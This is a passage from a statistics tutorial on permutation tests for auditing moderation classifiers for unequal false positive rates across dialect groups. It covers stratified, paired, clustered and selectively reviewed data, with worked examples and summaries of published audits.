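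The auditor can also estimate how much of the gap remains after adjusting both groups to the same mix of topics. This is a simple form of the weighted evaluation that Pfohl and colleagues recommend. In the combined sample, 30% of messages are about medicine. With that mix, group A's rate would be 0.3 × 17.5% + 0.7 × 4.2% = 8.2%, and group B's would be 7.8%, so about 0.4 of the original 3 points remain. The approximate 95% interval for the adjusted gap runs from −2.0 to 2.8 points, so a modest gap within topics is still possible.

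Stratifying can also reveal a gap that doesn't appear in the overall rates. Suppose group A sends 100 messages about medicine, of which the classifier flags 30, and 900 others, of which it flags 36. Group B sends 400 about medicine, of which it flags 60, and 600 others, of which it flags 6. Both groups have an overall FPR of 6.6%. But the classifier flags group A twice as often on medicine (30% against 15%) and four times as often on everything else (4% against 1%). The stratified test gives a p-value of about 0.000002.

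Adding up flags across strata works best when the gap has the same direction in most of them. If the classifier flags group A more often on medicine and group B more often on politics, the two gaps can cancel out. Squaring each stratum's gap before adding avoids this, and the test is still exact as long as the auditor chose the statistic in advance. A stratum with messages from only one group contributes nothing, so dividing messages into very narrow topics wastes data.

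### When the covariate is continuous

Topics are discrete, but an auditor might prefer to adjust for a continuous variable, such as a severity score from 0 to 1 or a numerical representation of a message's meaning. The null hypothesis is then conditional independence, which means that among messages with exactly the same value of that variable, whether the classifier flags a message is unrelated to its writer's group.

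Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no useful test of this hypothesis can be exact in general. If a test's false-alarm rate is at most 5% for every continuous distribution that satisfies the null hypothesis, its power is also at most 5% against every continuous alternative, whatever the sample size, so it does no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time. Only the covariate has to be continuous, so the result covers the comparison of yes-or-no flags between two groups.

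The problem is roughly that no two messages have exactly the same score, so the auditor never sees two that are strictly comparable. Any pattern in the data could have arisen because tiny differences in the score, perhaps in the tenth decimal place, determine both who writes a message and whether the classifier flags it. A test that must avoid false alarms even in such contrived cases can hardly ever reject.

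Rounding the score to many decimal places doesn't help, because the rounded values still rarely repeat. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Kim, Neykov and colleagues, 2021) shows that this limits a test's power. If 100 messages have covariates drawn from 50 trillion equally likely values, the paper's bound implies that any test valid at the 5% level for all discrete covariates has at most about 7% power.

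A local permutation test divides the covariate into bins and shuffles group labels within each one, as a stratified test does with topics. It is approximately valid if the chance of a flag, or the chance that a message comes from group A, changes smoothly with the covariate. Wide bins risk false alarms because they mix messages that aren't comparable. If the bins stay the same, more data increases this risk because the test can detect smaller differences within each bin. Narrower bins reduce the risk but also reduce power, because fewer of them contain messages from both groups. Kim and colleagues partly avoid this trade-off by shuffling within fine bins but calculating the statistic over coarser ones.

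Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, let the auditor choose the bins after seeing the covariates, but not the flags or group labels. For example, the auditor could sort messages by severity and pair each with its neighbour. The paper proves that the false-alarm rate exceeds the stated level by at most

4 × Σ (m − 1) × d_flag × d_group,

where the sum runs over the bins and m is the number of messages in a bin. For yes-or-no flags, d_flag is the largest difference in the chance of a flag between two messages in the bin, and d_group is the largest difference in the chance of coming from group A. Because the two differences are multiplied, the test is exact if either is zero in every bin.

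With 1,000 pairs, differences of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of a flag and 1 point in the chance of coming from group A raise the false-alarm rate by at most 4 × 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.04, so a test at the 5% level has a false-alarm rate of at most 9%. With differences of 1 point and 5 points, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Chen and colleagues prove a tighter bound for statistics that add up a separate result from each bin. They also show that, under smoothness conditions, using pairs instead of larger bins reduces power by at most a constant factor.

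Shah and Peters suggest another approximate method, which predicts the flag and the group from the covariate, then tests whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. It doesn't require binning the covariate, but the predictions must be reasonably accurate.

For most audits, it is simpler to make the bins part of the hypothesis. A stratified test can exactly test the hypothesis that the two groups have equal FPRs within each of five severity bands. The conclusion is less specific, though, because a rejection might only mean that group A's messages are more severe within some of the bands.

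### Pairs of rewritten messages

An auditor can hold content fixed much more tightly by writing each message in two versions, say standard English and African American English, and running the classifier on both. For each pair, the classifier can flag both versions, neither, only the African American English version, or only the standard English version.

Let p₁₀ be the probability that the classifier flags only the dialect version, p₀₁ the probability that it flags only the standard version, and p₁₁ the probability that it flags both. The FPR is p₁₁ + p₁₀ for dialect versions and p₁₁ + p₀₁ for standard versions, so the two rates are equal exactly when p₁₀ = p₀₁. In that case, swapping the two versions leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so the outcomes are exchangeable within pairs and the weak and strong nulls again coincide.

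When each message has two versions, equal FPRs guarantee exchangeability only because the outcome is yes or no. Suppose a classifier instead gives severity ratings of 0, 1 or 2, and the only pairs of ratings that occur are (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0), equally often. Both versions then have the same distribution of ratings, but swapping them produces pairs that never occur. *Marginal homogeneity tests with panel data* (Bugni, Bunting and Ren, 2024) shows that shuffling within units is exact under exchangeability, and that with two measurements per unit it is also valid in large samples when only the two distributions match. With three or more measurements, the large-sample result fails unless the statistic is studentized. In the paper's simulations with three measurements, an unstudentized test at the 5% level rejected a true null hypothesis about 13% of the time. This matters for an auditor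 who writes each message in three or more dialects, because equal FPRs then don't guarantee exchangeability even for yes-or-no flags.

When each message has two versions, the permutation test swaps the outcomes in each pair with probability one half. Swapping changes nothing if both versions got the same verdict, so the result depends only on the discordant pairs, where the verdicts differ. Under the null hypothesis, the error in a discordant pair is equally likely to be in either version. This is the exact form of McNemar's test (McNemar, 1947).

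Suppose the classifier flags only the dialect version in 12 pairs and only the standard version in 3. The chance of at least 12 heads in 15 tosses of a fair coin is

(455 + 105 + 15 + 1) / 32,768 = 0.0176,

so the two-sided p-value is 0.035. The usual large-sample formula gives 0.020. At least six discordant pairs are necessary for significance at the 5% level, because even five out of five gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0625.

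Pairing can greatly increase power. Suppose those 15 pairs come from a set of 200, and the classifier flags both versions in another 20. In total, it has flagged 32 dialect versions (16%) and 23 standard versions (11.5%). Fisher's test ignores the pairing and gives a p-value of about 0.25 for the difference between these rates. Most of the variation in flags comes from the messages' content, and pairing removes it.

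The pairs still have to be independent of each other. If an auditor builds many pairs from variants of one template, those pairs form a cluster and need a different shuffle.

### Assigning the group cue at random

The test for real users depends on an assumption about how the auditor sampled their messages. If the auditor controls the group cue, random assignment can replace that assumption, as it did in Fisher's tea experiment.

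For example, an auditor could take 2,000 benign messages, pick 1,000 at random to submit in African American English and submit the rest in standard English. Under the null hypothesis that dialect doesn't change any message's verdict, the only thing left to chance is which version of each message the auditor submits. Shuffling the dialect labels repeats that random step, so the test is exact. It is exact even if all 2,000 messages come from one user or concern one topic, provided that the version submitted for one message doesn't affect the verdict on another.

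Random assignment also avoids the problem with continuous covariates. Shah and Peters note that conditional independence is testable when the distribution of one variable given the covariate is known, and here the auditor set that distribution. But the shuffle has to match the assignment, so if the auditor assigned dialects separately within each topic, the shuffle must stay within topics too.

Submitting both versions of every message gives more information than submitting one at random, but it isn't always possible. A system that uses account history may react to the repetition, and human moderators may notice it. When an auditor can submit both, tossing a coin to decide which goes first in each pair helps keep a classifier update between batches from being mistaken for an effect of dialect.

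If a classifier always returns the same verdict for the same text, a single discordant pair proves that rewording can change a verdict. McNemar's test is still useful for checking whether such changes go against one dialect more often than the other in the wider population of messages. The experiment measures the effect of a cue, such as a name or a handful of spellings, and not the effect of belonging to a group.

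### Two paired audits from 2026

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) audited filters that screen prompts for image generators. They had a language model rewrite 2,400 harmless image captions and 2,216 harmful prompts from standard American English into each of five other English dialects. They compared the verdicts with McNemar's test, using the exact version when there were fewer than 25 discordant pairs.

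One open-source filter, NSFW-T, wrongly flagged 15.58% of the harmless prompts in standard English and 32.37% in African American English. That is about 403 more prompts flagged only in the dialect version than flagged only in the standard version, which is far too many to be chance. But the results varied a great deal by dialect and by filter:

| Harmless prompts flagged | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI moderation |
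|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.58% | 3.79% | 0.21% |
| African American English | 32.37% | 8.08% | 0.09% |
| Chicano English | 43.75% | 2.83% | 0.21% |
| Indian English | 15.70% | 1.29% | 0.17% |
| Jamaican English | 8.04% | 6.46% | 0.17% |

OpenAI's moderation model hardly ever flagged a harmless prompt in any dialect, but it missed more harmful prompts in African American English (73.1%) and Jamaican English (74.6%) than in standard English (70.0%).

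A filter might react badly to any unfamiliar text. To check, Kim, Choi and Kim added random typos to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did, as measured by a model that represents text numerically. Typos barely changed NSFW-T's FPR, so the effect of African American English on that filter wasn't a general reaction to odd spelling. African American English raised LatentGuard's FPR by 4.3 points, but typos raised it by 3.1, so most of the 4.3-point increase might have little to do with dialect.

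The other audit, *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, is about the groups that messages mention. It tested four language models on HateCheck, a public suite of test sentences for hate speech detection. The suite has 421 templates, 325 hateful and 96 non-hateful, whose wording is the same for seven groups except for the identity term.

One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When only statements from identical templates were compared, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Much of the raw gap came from statements containing reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes only for some groups. These statements accounted for 8 of the model's 13 false positives about Black people.

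Both models still missed hateful statements about women more often than otherwise identical statements about the other groups, Hy4 Preview by 8.3 percentage points and DeepSeek Flash by 4.4. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women, its output described the statement as personal dislike or as not targeting a group, but cited protected status for another group in the same template. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not significantly reduce either gap.

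The false positives in this audit illustrate the dispute over adjustment. Matching on templates removes reclaimed slurs from the comparison because not every group has an equivalent. Removing them is right for testing whether the identity term alone changes the verdict, but wrong for testing whether the classifier wrongly flags some communities' speech more often, since *Same Sentence, Different Construct* itself describes these errors as over-policing of how people talk within a group.

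The intervals in the HateCheck audit come from a bootstrap over templates. For an exact test, an auditor could shuffle the seven identity terms within each template, under the null hypothesis that the errors are exchangeable across groups.

### What rewritten text leaves out

A paired audit with machine-written dialect estimates how a classifier responds to a language model's version of that dialect. No native speakers wrote or checked the prompts in *Not Safe for All*, and the paper does not claim that they represent any community. Real speakers may mix dialect and standard English within a sentence, or use dialect only in certain settings. A language model may exaggerate the most recognizable features or reproduce stereotypes, which could make the measured gap larger than the one real users experience.

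Rewriting a message can also change its meaning. Kim, Choi and Kim translated every dialect prompt back into standard English and found negligible changes in toxicity and content. But for harmless prompts, the similarity between a standard prompt and its Chicano English version was 0.61, only slightly more than the 0.56 between two different standard prompts from the same category. Chicano English also had the largest increase in false positives on NSFW-T, so altered content may account for part of that increase.

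Even perfect translations would not measure the gap in FPR between real user groups. That gap depends on what people write about, and the harmless prompts in this audit began as photo captions. In the medicine example, a paired audit would correctly show that the classifier treats both groups' wording alike, but group A's FPR would still be more than twice group B's. A paired audit can also miss in-group expressions that have no standard equivalent, because a language model is unlikely to produce them when it rewrites a message from standard English.

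Studies of real text, by contrast, can control for content only approximately. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) compared six methods for scoring toxicity or sentiment on text from YouTube, Twitter and interviews. After controls for grammar, word categories and meaning, most of the methods still showed bias related to expressions from African American English. An auditor with the budget for both designs could test real messages within strata and have speakers of the dialect write the paired versions. If both tests show a gap in the same direction, a difference in topics is unlikely to explain the paired result, and artificial wording is unlikely to explain the result with real messages.

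## When messages are not independent

Fisher's test gave a p-value of 0.0166 for the running example, on the assumption that the 2,000 messages were independent. Messages on a real platform are often related:

- One user may send many messages. If the classifier misreads that user's dialect or humour, it may wrongly flag a lot of them.
- Users copy and forward text, and a classifier that always gives the same text the same verdict repeats its mistake on every copy.
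- Coordinated campaigns, such as petition drives, produce near-identical messages from many accounts.
- One annotator may supply the reference labels for hundreds of messages. A strict annotator calls borderline messages harmful, which leaves mostly easy ones in the benign set.
- A classifier update can change the error rate for every message sent after it.

Messages whose errors may be related form a cluster. If each cluster falls mostly within one group, shuffling messages one at a time breaks the clusters up. The shuffled gaps in error rates then vary less than real gaps do, and the p-value is too small.

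### How much clustering changes the p-value

Suppose each user in the running example sent ten of the messages, and errors on two messages from the same user have a correlation of 0.1. Then, if the classifier wrongly flags one of a user's messages, the chance that it wrongly flags another is about 17% instead of 8%.

With m messages per user and a correlation of ρ, the variance of an error rate grows by a factor known as the design effect:

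1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9.

The standard error therefore grows by a factor of √1.9, or 1.38. Under the normal approximation, the 3-point gap is then 1.79 standard errors instead of 2.47, and the p-value rises from 0.013 to 0.073. An auditor who ignored the clustering and tested at the 5% level would raise a false alarm in about 15% of samples with no true gap.

Uneven activity makes this worse. If one user sent 100 of a group's messages and 90 others sent ten each, the m in the formula becomes the cluster size averaged over messages rather than users, which is 19, and the group's design effect is 2.8.

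Exact copies have a correlation of 1. If 31 of group A's 95 flags were on copies of a single message, keeping one copy would leave 65 flags among 970 messages, or 6.7%, and the gap with group B's 6.5% would nearly disappear. Removing copies also means that the FPR describes distinct messages instead of all traffic. An auditor who wants the FPR for all traffic should keep the copies and treat them as one cluster.

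Clustering also increases the number of messages an audit needs. The sample size formula gave 1,280 messages per group for rates of 6.5% and 9.5%, and a design effect of 1.9 raises that to about 2,430. Collecting more messages from the same users soon adds little, because when the correlation between a user's messages is 0.1, they provide no more information than ten independent messages would, however many the user sends.

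### Shuffling whole users

When each user belongs to one group, the auditor can shuffle users instead of messages:

1. For each user, count the benign messages and the flagged ones among them.
2. Shuffle the group labels among users, so that all of a user's messages move together.
3. Recompute the gap after each shuffle, and calculate the p-value as before.

If several users took part in the same campaign, the auditor should merge them into one cluster and move the whole campaign at once.

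The number of users now limits how small the p-value can be. With three users in each group, there are only 20 ways to choose which three go into pile A. If every user sends the same number of messages, the limits are:

| Users per group | Possible arrangements | Smallest one-sided p-value | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 1/20 (0.050) | 1/10 (0.100) |
| 4 | 70 | 1/70 (0.014) | 1/35 (0.029) |
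| 5 | 252 | 1/252 (0.004) | 1/126 (0.008) |

With three users per group, a two-sided test at the 5% level can never reject, even if each user sent a million messages.

Shuffling users also requires a stronger null hypothesis than shuffling single flags, where equal FPRs were enough to make the outcomes exchangeable. Each user's record is a pair of numbers, messages sent and messages flagged, and shuffling users is exact only if these pairs have the same joint distribution in both groups. Groups with equal FPRs can still differ in how active their users are or in how concentrated the errors are among a few users.

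Either difference can cause false alarms. Suppose both groups have the same number of users and the same FPR, and all messages are independent, but group A's users send 20 messages each while group B's send five. After shuffling users, each group averages about 12.5 messages per user. In large samples, this makes the standard error too small by a factor of 1.25, and a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm about 12% of the time. Shuffling individual messages would have been exact here, so shuffling whole users isn't always safer.

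The groups can also differ in within-user correlation. Suppose group A has 50 users and group B has 150, each user has ten messages, and the FPR is 8% in both groups. If the within-user correlation is 0.3 in A and zero in B, the test's false-alarm rate is about 14%.

Studentizing the gap helps in both cases, provided the standard error comes from users and not from messages. Let m_u be the number of benign messages from user u, f_u the number flagged, r each group's FPR and M each group's total number of messages. The statistic is

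S = (r_A − r_B) / √(Σ_A (f_u − r_A m_u)² / M_A² + Σ_B (f_u − r_B m_u)² / M_B²),

where each sum runs over the users in one group. The test remains exact if the users' records are exchangeable. If only the FPRs are equal, Chung and Romano's theorem still makes it approximately valid, because in large samples an FPR behaves like an average of independent contributions, one per user. This needs many users in each group, with no single user dominating. Five users per group are too few for the approximation to be trustworthy.

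Exact tests for groups with unequal spread exist only in special cases. Toulis (2019) constructs one in *Life After Bootstrap* for comparing two averages with 30 observations. The method sorts the data into artificial clusters that all have the same mix of the two groups, then flips the signs of whole clusters at random. It assumes that deviations from each group's average are symmetric around zero. Flags violate this assumption because, with an FPR of 8%, an outcome is either 0.92 above the average or 0.08 below it.

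An auditor who hasn't yet collected the data can more simply sample users independently and take one random message from each. The outcomes are then independent 0s and 1s, so equal rates again guarantee exchangeability, and Fisher's test is exact regardless of differences in activity. If every user is equally likely to enter the sample, the test compares the average user's FPR. If a user's chance is proportional to the number of benign messages they send, it compares the FPR across all benign messages.

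### Shuffling within clusters and periods

Some clusters contain messages from both groups. A discussion thread may include users from both, and an annotator usually reviews messages from both. The auditor can then shuffle group labels within each cluster, as within topics. Anything that raises or lowers the error rate for a whole cluster affects both groups in it equally. The test is exact if outcomes within a cluster are exchangeable under the null hypothesis.

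If a user sent several messages in the same thread, those messages must still get the same group label in every shuffle. The auditor would shuffle group labels among the users within each thread, or keep one message per user in each thread.

A classifier update can create a gap in error rates between groups that sent their messages at different times. Suppose an update raises the FPR from 5% to 12% for everyone. If 70% of group A's messages and 30% of group B's come from after the update, their overall FPRs are 9.9% and 7.1%. This gap of 2.8 points is almost as large as the one in the running example, even though the classifier treated both groups the same. Shuffling the group labels separately before and after the update gives an exact test, as long as the error rate was steady within each period.

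Error rates can also change gradually, for example as slang changes, so they vary even within a single period. But if messages are sampled independently, the bound from Chen and colleagues for shuffling within bins also applies when the bins are periods of time.

Suppose 2,000 messages arrive over several months, while the chance of a flag drifts by 0.02 percentage points a day and group A's share of traffic drifts by 0.1 points a day. With one-day periods, the excess false-alarm rate is at most 4 × 2,000 × 0.0002 × 0.001, or 0.16 percentage points. With one-week periods, both changes are seven times as large, so the bound rises 49-fold to 7.8 points. Short periods are therefore much safer, as long as most of them contain messages from both groups.

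### Evidence from household surveys

Survey statisticians face the same problem because they often sample whole neighbourhoods. Toth (2017), in *A Permutation Test on Complex Sample Data*, simulated a population of 500 clusters with 20 members each, in which most of the variation in the outcome was between clusters. Toth gave members three kinds of group label: A was decided by a coin toss for each person, B was more common in some clusters than in others, and C was the same for everyone in a cluster.

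Toth drew 2,000 samples of 20 clusters with no true difference between the groups. The ordinary permutation test gave accurate p-values for label A, even though the outcomes were strongly clustered, because label A was unrelated to the clusters. For labels B and C, its p-values were too low. In an audit that compares dialect groups, the dialect label resembles label C if the clusters are users, and label B if they are threads or annotators.

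Toth's alternative estimates each cluster's average, shuffles these averages among clusters, shuffles the remaining deviations within each cluster, and adds the two back together. Its p-values closely matched the true ones for all three labels, but the method reduces power. For label C, it detected a real difference 54% of the time, about as often as a t-test on 20 observations (56%), because a sample of 20 uniform clusters contains only 20 independent labels.

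The same study compared the ordinary test with a version that used sampling weights, on samples in which some members were more likely to be selected than others. Both tests still worked when one group was sampled at twice the rate of the other. But when the chance of selection depended on the outcome, the ordinary test at the 5% level rejected a true null hypothesis only 0.4% of the time, while the weighted test rejected it 5% of the time. When selection depended on both the outcome and the group, again only the weighted test gave reasonable p-values.

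Toth then compared households with and without a college-educated main earner in the 2015 US Consumer Expenditure Survey, which had 50,762 suitable households in 115 clusters. A permutation test that ignored the clusters found all four differences significant, but two of them vanished when the test took clusters into account:

| | College-educated | Not college-educated | p-value ignoring clusters | p-value with clusters |
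|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average household income | $94,584 | $46,487 | 0 | 0 |
| Average family size | 2.58 | 2.79 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Has a vehicle | 93.3% | 87.1% | 0 | 0.39 |
| Spends money on tobacco | 6.1% | 18.7% | 0 | 0 |

(The zeros should be small positive numbers, for the reason Phipson and Smyth give.)

This is good evidence that ignoring clusters can change an audit's conclusion, but weaker evidence that the two differences aren't real. Toth says the loss of power leaves that question open. The method also isn't exact, because it shuffles estimates rather than observed values. The proof that it works in large samples assumes that the number of observations per cluster far exceeds the square of the number of clusters. The survey had 115 clusters, the square of which is about 13,000, but averaged only about 440 households per cluster. Moderation data are even further from this condition,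 since they typically have thousands of users with a few messages each. Shuffling whole users or shuffling within clusters is better for an audit.

### When only some shuffles are allowed

The proof that a permutation test is exact requires the allowed shuffles to form a mathematical group, so applying two allowed shuffles in a row must give another allowed shuffle. Shuffling within calendar weeks meets this requirement because every outcome stays in its own week. An auditor worried about drift might instead allow any shuffle that moves each outcome by at most seven days, but the proof then fails because two such shuffles can move an outcome by 14 days.

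Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions*, give a small example of the damage. In terms of an audit, suppose there are four messages with independent scores from one continuous distribution, the first two from group A and the last two from group B. The statistic is the total score in pile A. The auditor allows three arrangements:

- Leave everything in place.
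- Swap message 1 with 3, and 2 with 4.
- Swap message 1 with 4, and 2 with 3.

Both swaps put group B's two messages in pile A, so they give the same total. Group A's real total is higher half the time by chance. When it is, the real arrangement ranks first of three and the p-value is 1/3, so a test at level 1/3 rejects half the time. The missing arrangement comes from doing both swaps in turn, which exchanges 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. Adding it makes the set a mathematical group and raises the smallest p-value to 2/4.

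The real arrangement can be identified from the list, because applying the three allowed moves to either swapped arrangement would have produced a different list. Under the null hypothesis, the real data should be equally likely to be any item on the list, but only one item could have generated this list.

Ramdas and colleagues repair the test with one extra random shuffle:

1. Draw a shuffle, σ₀, at random from the allowed set, and apply its reverse to the real data.
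2. Draw m more shuffles from the same set, and apply each one to the result of step 1.
3. Count how many of these m data sets have a statistic at least as large as that of the real data, and call this b. The p-value is (b + 1) / (m + 1).

Nobody can now work out the real arrangement from the list, so the p-value is valid for any fixed set of shuffles, even if some are more likely than others. If the auditor uses the whole set in the four-message example, the p-value is 1/3 in only a sixth of samples. In *Restricted Block Permutation for Two-Sample Testing*, Ho (2025) applies this correction to swaps between blocks of similar items and argues that such narrow shuffles can increase power.

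The drawback, as with Hoeffding's randomized test, is that chance can determine the result, because the p-value depends on σ₀ no matter how many other shuffles the auditor draws.

Barber and Ramdas (2026) show in *Monte Carlo testing* that, for certain restricted shuffles, a test at level α using the ordinary p-value has a false-alarm rate of at most 2α. An auditor who wants a 5% guarantee can therefore test at the 2.5% level. The main condition is that, under the null hypothesis and given some third quantity, the real data and a shuffled copy behave like two independent draws from one distribution. The auditor must also fix the statistic in advance and draw the shuffled copies independently of one another.

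To meet this condition for a seven-day limit, the auditor can make each copy with two successive random shuffles, each moving outcomes by at most three and a half days. The arrangement after the first shuffle is the third quantity. The real data and the copy are each one random short shuffle away from it, because the reverse of a short shuffle is also a short shuffle. A single seven-day shuffle may not meet the condition. Barber and Ramdas construct an extreme case, with a different kind of distance limit, in which about 18% of samples of n observations give a p-value of 1/n or less, which is 0.01 or less for 100 observations.

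They also bound the false-alarm rate of tests that use balanced shuffles, which put half of each real group into each pile. The bound is roughly 2α plus 2/n, assuming that a quantity in the proof grows in proportion to the sample size, which they expect but don't prove. Under that assumption, a test of 2,000 messages at the 5% level would have a false-alarm rate of at most about 10%. At the 0.1% level the bound is about 0.3%, so very small p-values from balanced shuffles are less reliable.

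A factor of two also appears in permutation tests for regression coefficients. In *Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model*, Li, Zhou and Zhang (2026) construct cases where one such test, with ties counted as half, has a false-alarm rate of exactly 2α, so nobody can improve the 2α bound without adding assumptions. Such cases may be unusual, since the rate was between 0.4% and 3% in the paper's simulations at the 5% level.

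None of these results protects against drift. The correction and the factor of two account for using a set of shuffles that isn't a group, but both assume that, under the null hypothesis, every ordering of the outcomes is equally likely, including orderings that move a flag from January to June. If the error rate changes over time, the auditor should shuffle within short periods and rely on the bound from Chen and colleagues.

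### Users and annotators at the same time

Messages can be clustered by user and by annotator at the same time. Merging all messages that share a user or an annotator could leave a single enormous cluster.

The data can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each annotator. Guo, Toulis and Wang (2026), in *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering*, give a regression test for such data. They assume that, given the covariates, reordering whole rows or whole columns doesn't change the joint distribution of the regression errors. This holds, for example, if each error is the sum of a user effect, an annotator effect and independent noise, each drawn at random from its own distribution.

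The test works as follows:

1. Choose a set of paired row and column reorderings that forms a group.
2. For each reordering, remove whatever the other covariates could explain, in either their original or their reordered positions.
3. Measure the remaining association between the outcome and the variable of interest, once with the real outcomes and once with the reordered ones.
4. Compare the smallest of the real associations with each of the reordered ones, and calculate the p-value from the number that are at least as large.

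Taking the smallest value in step 4 makes the test exact but conservative. Guo and colleagues simulated tables with 25 to 45 clusters in each direction. At the 5% level, their test had a false-alarm rate of 1.2% to 2.5%. Two t-tests with standard errors designed for two-way clustering reached 8.1% and 14.7% in the worst cases, and a bootstrap reached 9.5%.

A basic audit may not need the two-way test. If every annotator reviews messages from every user, and each user belongs to one group, user-level shuffling is enough because moving each user's whole row keeps every annotator's effect in place. The two-way test is more useful when the variable of interest depends on both the user and the annotator, such as whether the annotator speaks the user's dialect.

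Its guarantee is also hard to apply to flags. It requires the errors to be exchangeable whatever the covariates are, but the variance of a yes-or-no outcome depends on its probability. If topic affects the chance of a flag, the errors on different topics have different variances. Guo and colleagues have a version that allows unequal variances, but it requires symmetric errors, so it doesn't cover flags either.

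Empty cells also limit the test, because it can use only blocks in which every cell has data. Most messages get only two or three reviews, so a table of users by annotators is mostly blank. The reasons for missing cells must also be unrelated to the errors. When a fixed share of cells is missing at random, the largest complete block grows only with the logarithm of the table's size, so power grows very slowly. A platform that wants to separate user effects from annotator effects should plan to have a small panel of annotators all review the same users' messages.

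For data that also cover several time periods, Guo and colleagues reorder users and annotators the same way in every period and keep the periods in their original order. The test then stays exact under any time trend that affects all cells equally.

### When exchangeability is only approximate

No shuffle will match the real dependence perfectly. The harm a small mismatch can do to the test depends on the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

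Let X be the real data, and let hX be the same data after a random shuffle from the allowed group. For any permutation test that uses this group,

false-alarm rate ≤ α + d(X, hX),

where d is the total variation distance under the null hypothesis. The proof takes three steps:

1. After one random shuffle, further shuffling makes no difference to the distribution. The data hX are therefore exchangeable under the allowed shuffles, even if X is not.
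2. The test is exact for exchangeable data, so it rejects hX with probability at most α.
3. "The test rejects" is an event, so its probability under X can exceed its probability under hX by at most d(X, hX).

Kim and colleagues use the same reasoning for shuffles within bins, comparing the binned data with a version in which the two variables are independent within each bin. Barber and Ramdas prove a similar bound for shuffled copies that come from slightly the wrong distribution, and Li and colleagues prove one for weighted regression tests.

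The bound is most useful for rare problems. Suppose an auditor removes every campaign they can find and believes there is at most a 2% chance that the sample still contains one. If the data are otherwise exchangeable, the distance is at most 0.02, so a test at the 5% level has a false-alarm rate of at most 7%.

The bound is nearly useless for weak dependence that runs through the whole sample. In the running example with ten messages per user and a correlation of 0.1, an average of about 124 pairs of flags come from the same user, compared with about 57 after shuffling single messages. This count nearly always distinguishes real data from shuffled data, so the distance between them is close to 1 and the bound allows any false-alarm rate. The actual rate is about 15%, because the gap between two error rates is much less sensitive to clustering than the number of pairs is.

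## When only some messages are reviewed

In the running example, every message has a reference label. In real data, only some do, because companies spend most of their review budget where they expect to find problems. Reviewers mostly label messages after a classifier flags them, another user reports them, or the writer appeals. An auditor who compares false positive rates among those messages can find a spurious gap between groups or miss a real one.

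### Which messages get a label

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a typical process in which automated systems look for possible violations, trained staff assess each flagged account or conversation in context, and users can appeal. Meta prioritizes content for human review by how severe the harm could be, how fast the content is spreading, and how likely it is to break the rules. Meta (2024) adds that its reviewers used to spend most of their time on user reports, many of which concerned harmless posts.

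Appeals cover few decisions. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals (about one for every 29 bans) and overturned 42,000 bans (about 11% of appeals). The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) puts the share of successful appeals to online platforms at 30%. These success rates cover only people who chose to appeal, so if one group's members rarely do, appeals will reveal few of the mistakes made against them.

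Some platforms also draw random samples. A uniform sample is unbiased, but Unofficial Google Data Science's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) explains that on YouTube it typically contained too few violations for an accurate estimate. Pinterest therefore favours suspicious items. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a daily sample in which an item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to

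views × (risk score + a small constant).

The risk score comes from the company's safety models, and the constant gives even low-scoring items some chance of being sampled. A language model labels the sample, and people check a random part of it. This sampling method raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 compared with sampling by views alone.

### How review changes the odds of a flag

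Take the benign messages from one group, and let f be their true FPR. Suppose reviewers see a flagged message with probability r₁ and an unflagged one with probability r₀. Out of N benign messages, they see about N × f × r₁ flagged ones and N × (1 − f) × r₀ unflagged ones. Among the messages they see, the odds of a flag are therefore

f / (1 − f) × r₁ / r₀.

Selective review multiplies the true odds of a false positive by the review ratio, k = r₁ / r₀, so a true FPR of f becomes kf / (kf + 1 − f) in the reviewed sample.

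If k is the same in both groups, equal FPRs stay equal in the sample. If a separate random draw also decides whether reviewers see each message, the outcomes are still independent 0s and 1s with one common probability, so shuffling group labels among the reviewed benign messages still gives an exact test. The review rates can differ between groups. For example, k is 10 in both groups if reviewers see 100% of flagged and 10% of unflagged messages in group A, and 50% and 5% in group B.

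The estimated rates will be wrong, though. Suppose reviewers in the running example see every flagged message but only 10% of the others. They see about 95 flagged and 90 unflagged messages from group A, and 65 flagged and 94 unflagged from group B. The sampled rates are 51% and 41%, so the gap grows from 3 percentage points to 10. The odds ratio is still about 1.5, because dividing one group's odds by the other's cancels k. An auditor can therefore report the odds ratio and its exact interval, but not the gap in percentage points. Reviewing fewer messages also weakens the evidence, raising Fisher's p-value from 0.0166 to about 0.07.

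### When the review ratio differs between groups

Now suppose the FPR is 1% in both groups. Reviewers see every flagged message, but only 5% of group A's unflagged messages and 10% of group B's. With 10,000 benign messages per group, the expected counts are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all reviewed | 100 | 100 |
| Unflagged | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Unflagged and reviewed | 495 | 990 |
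| True FPR | 1% | 1% |
| FPR among reviewed messages | 16.8% | 9.2% |

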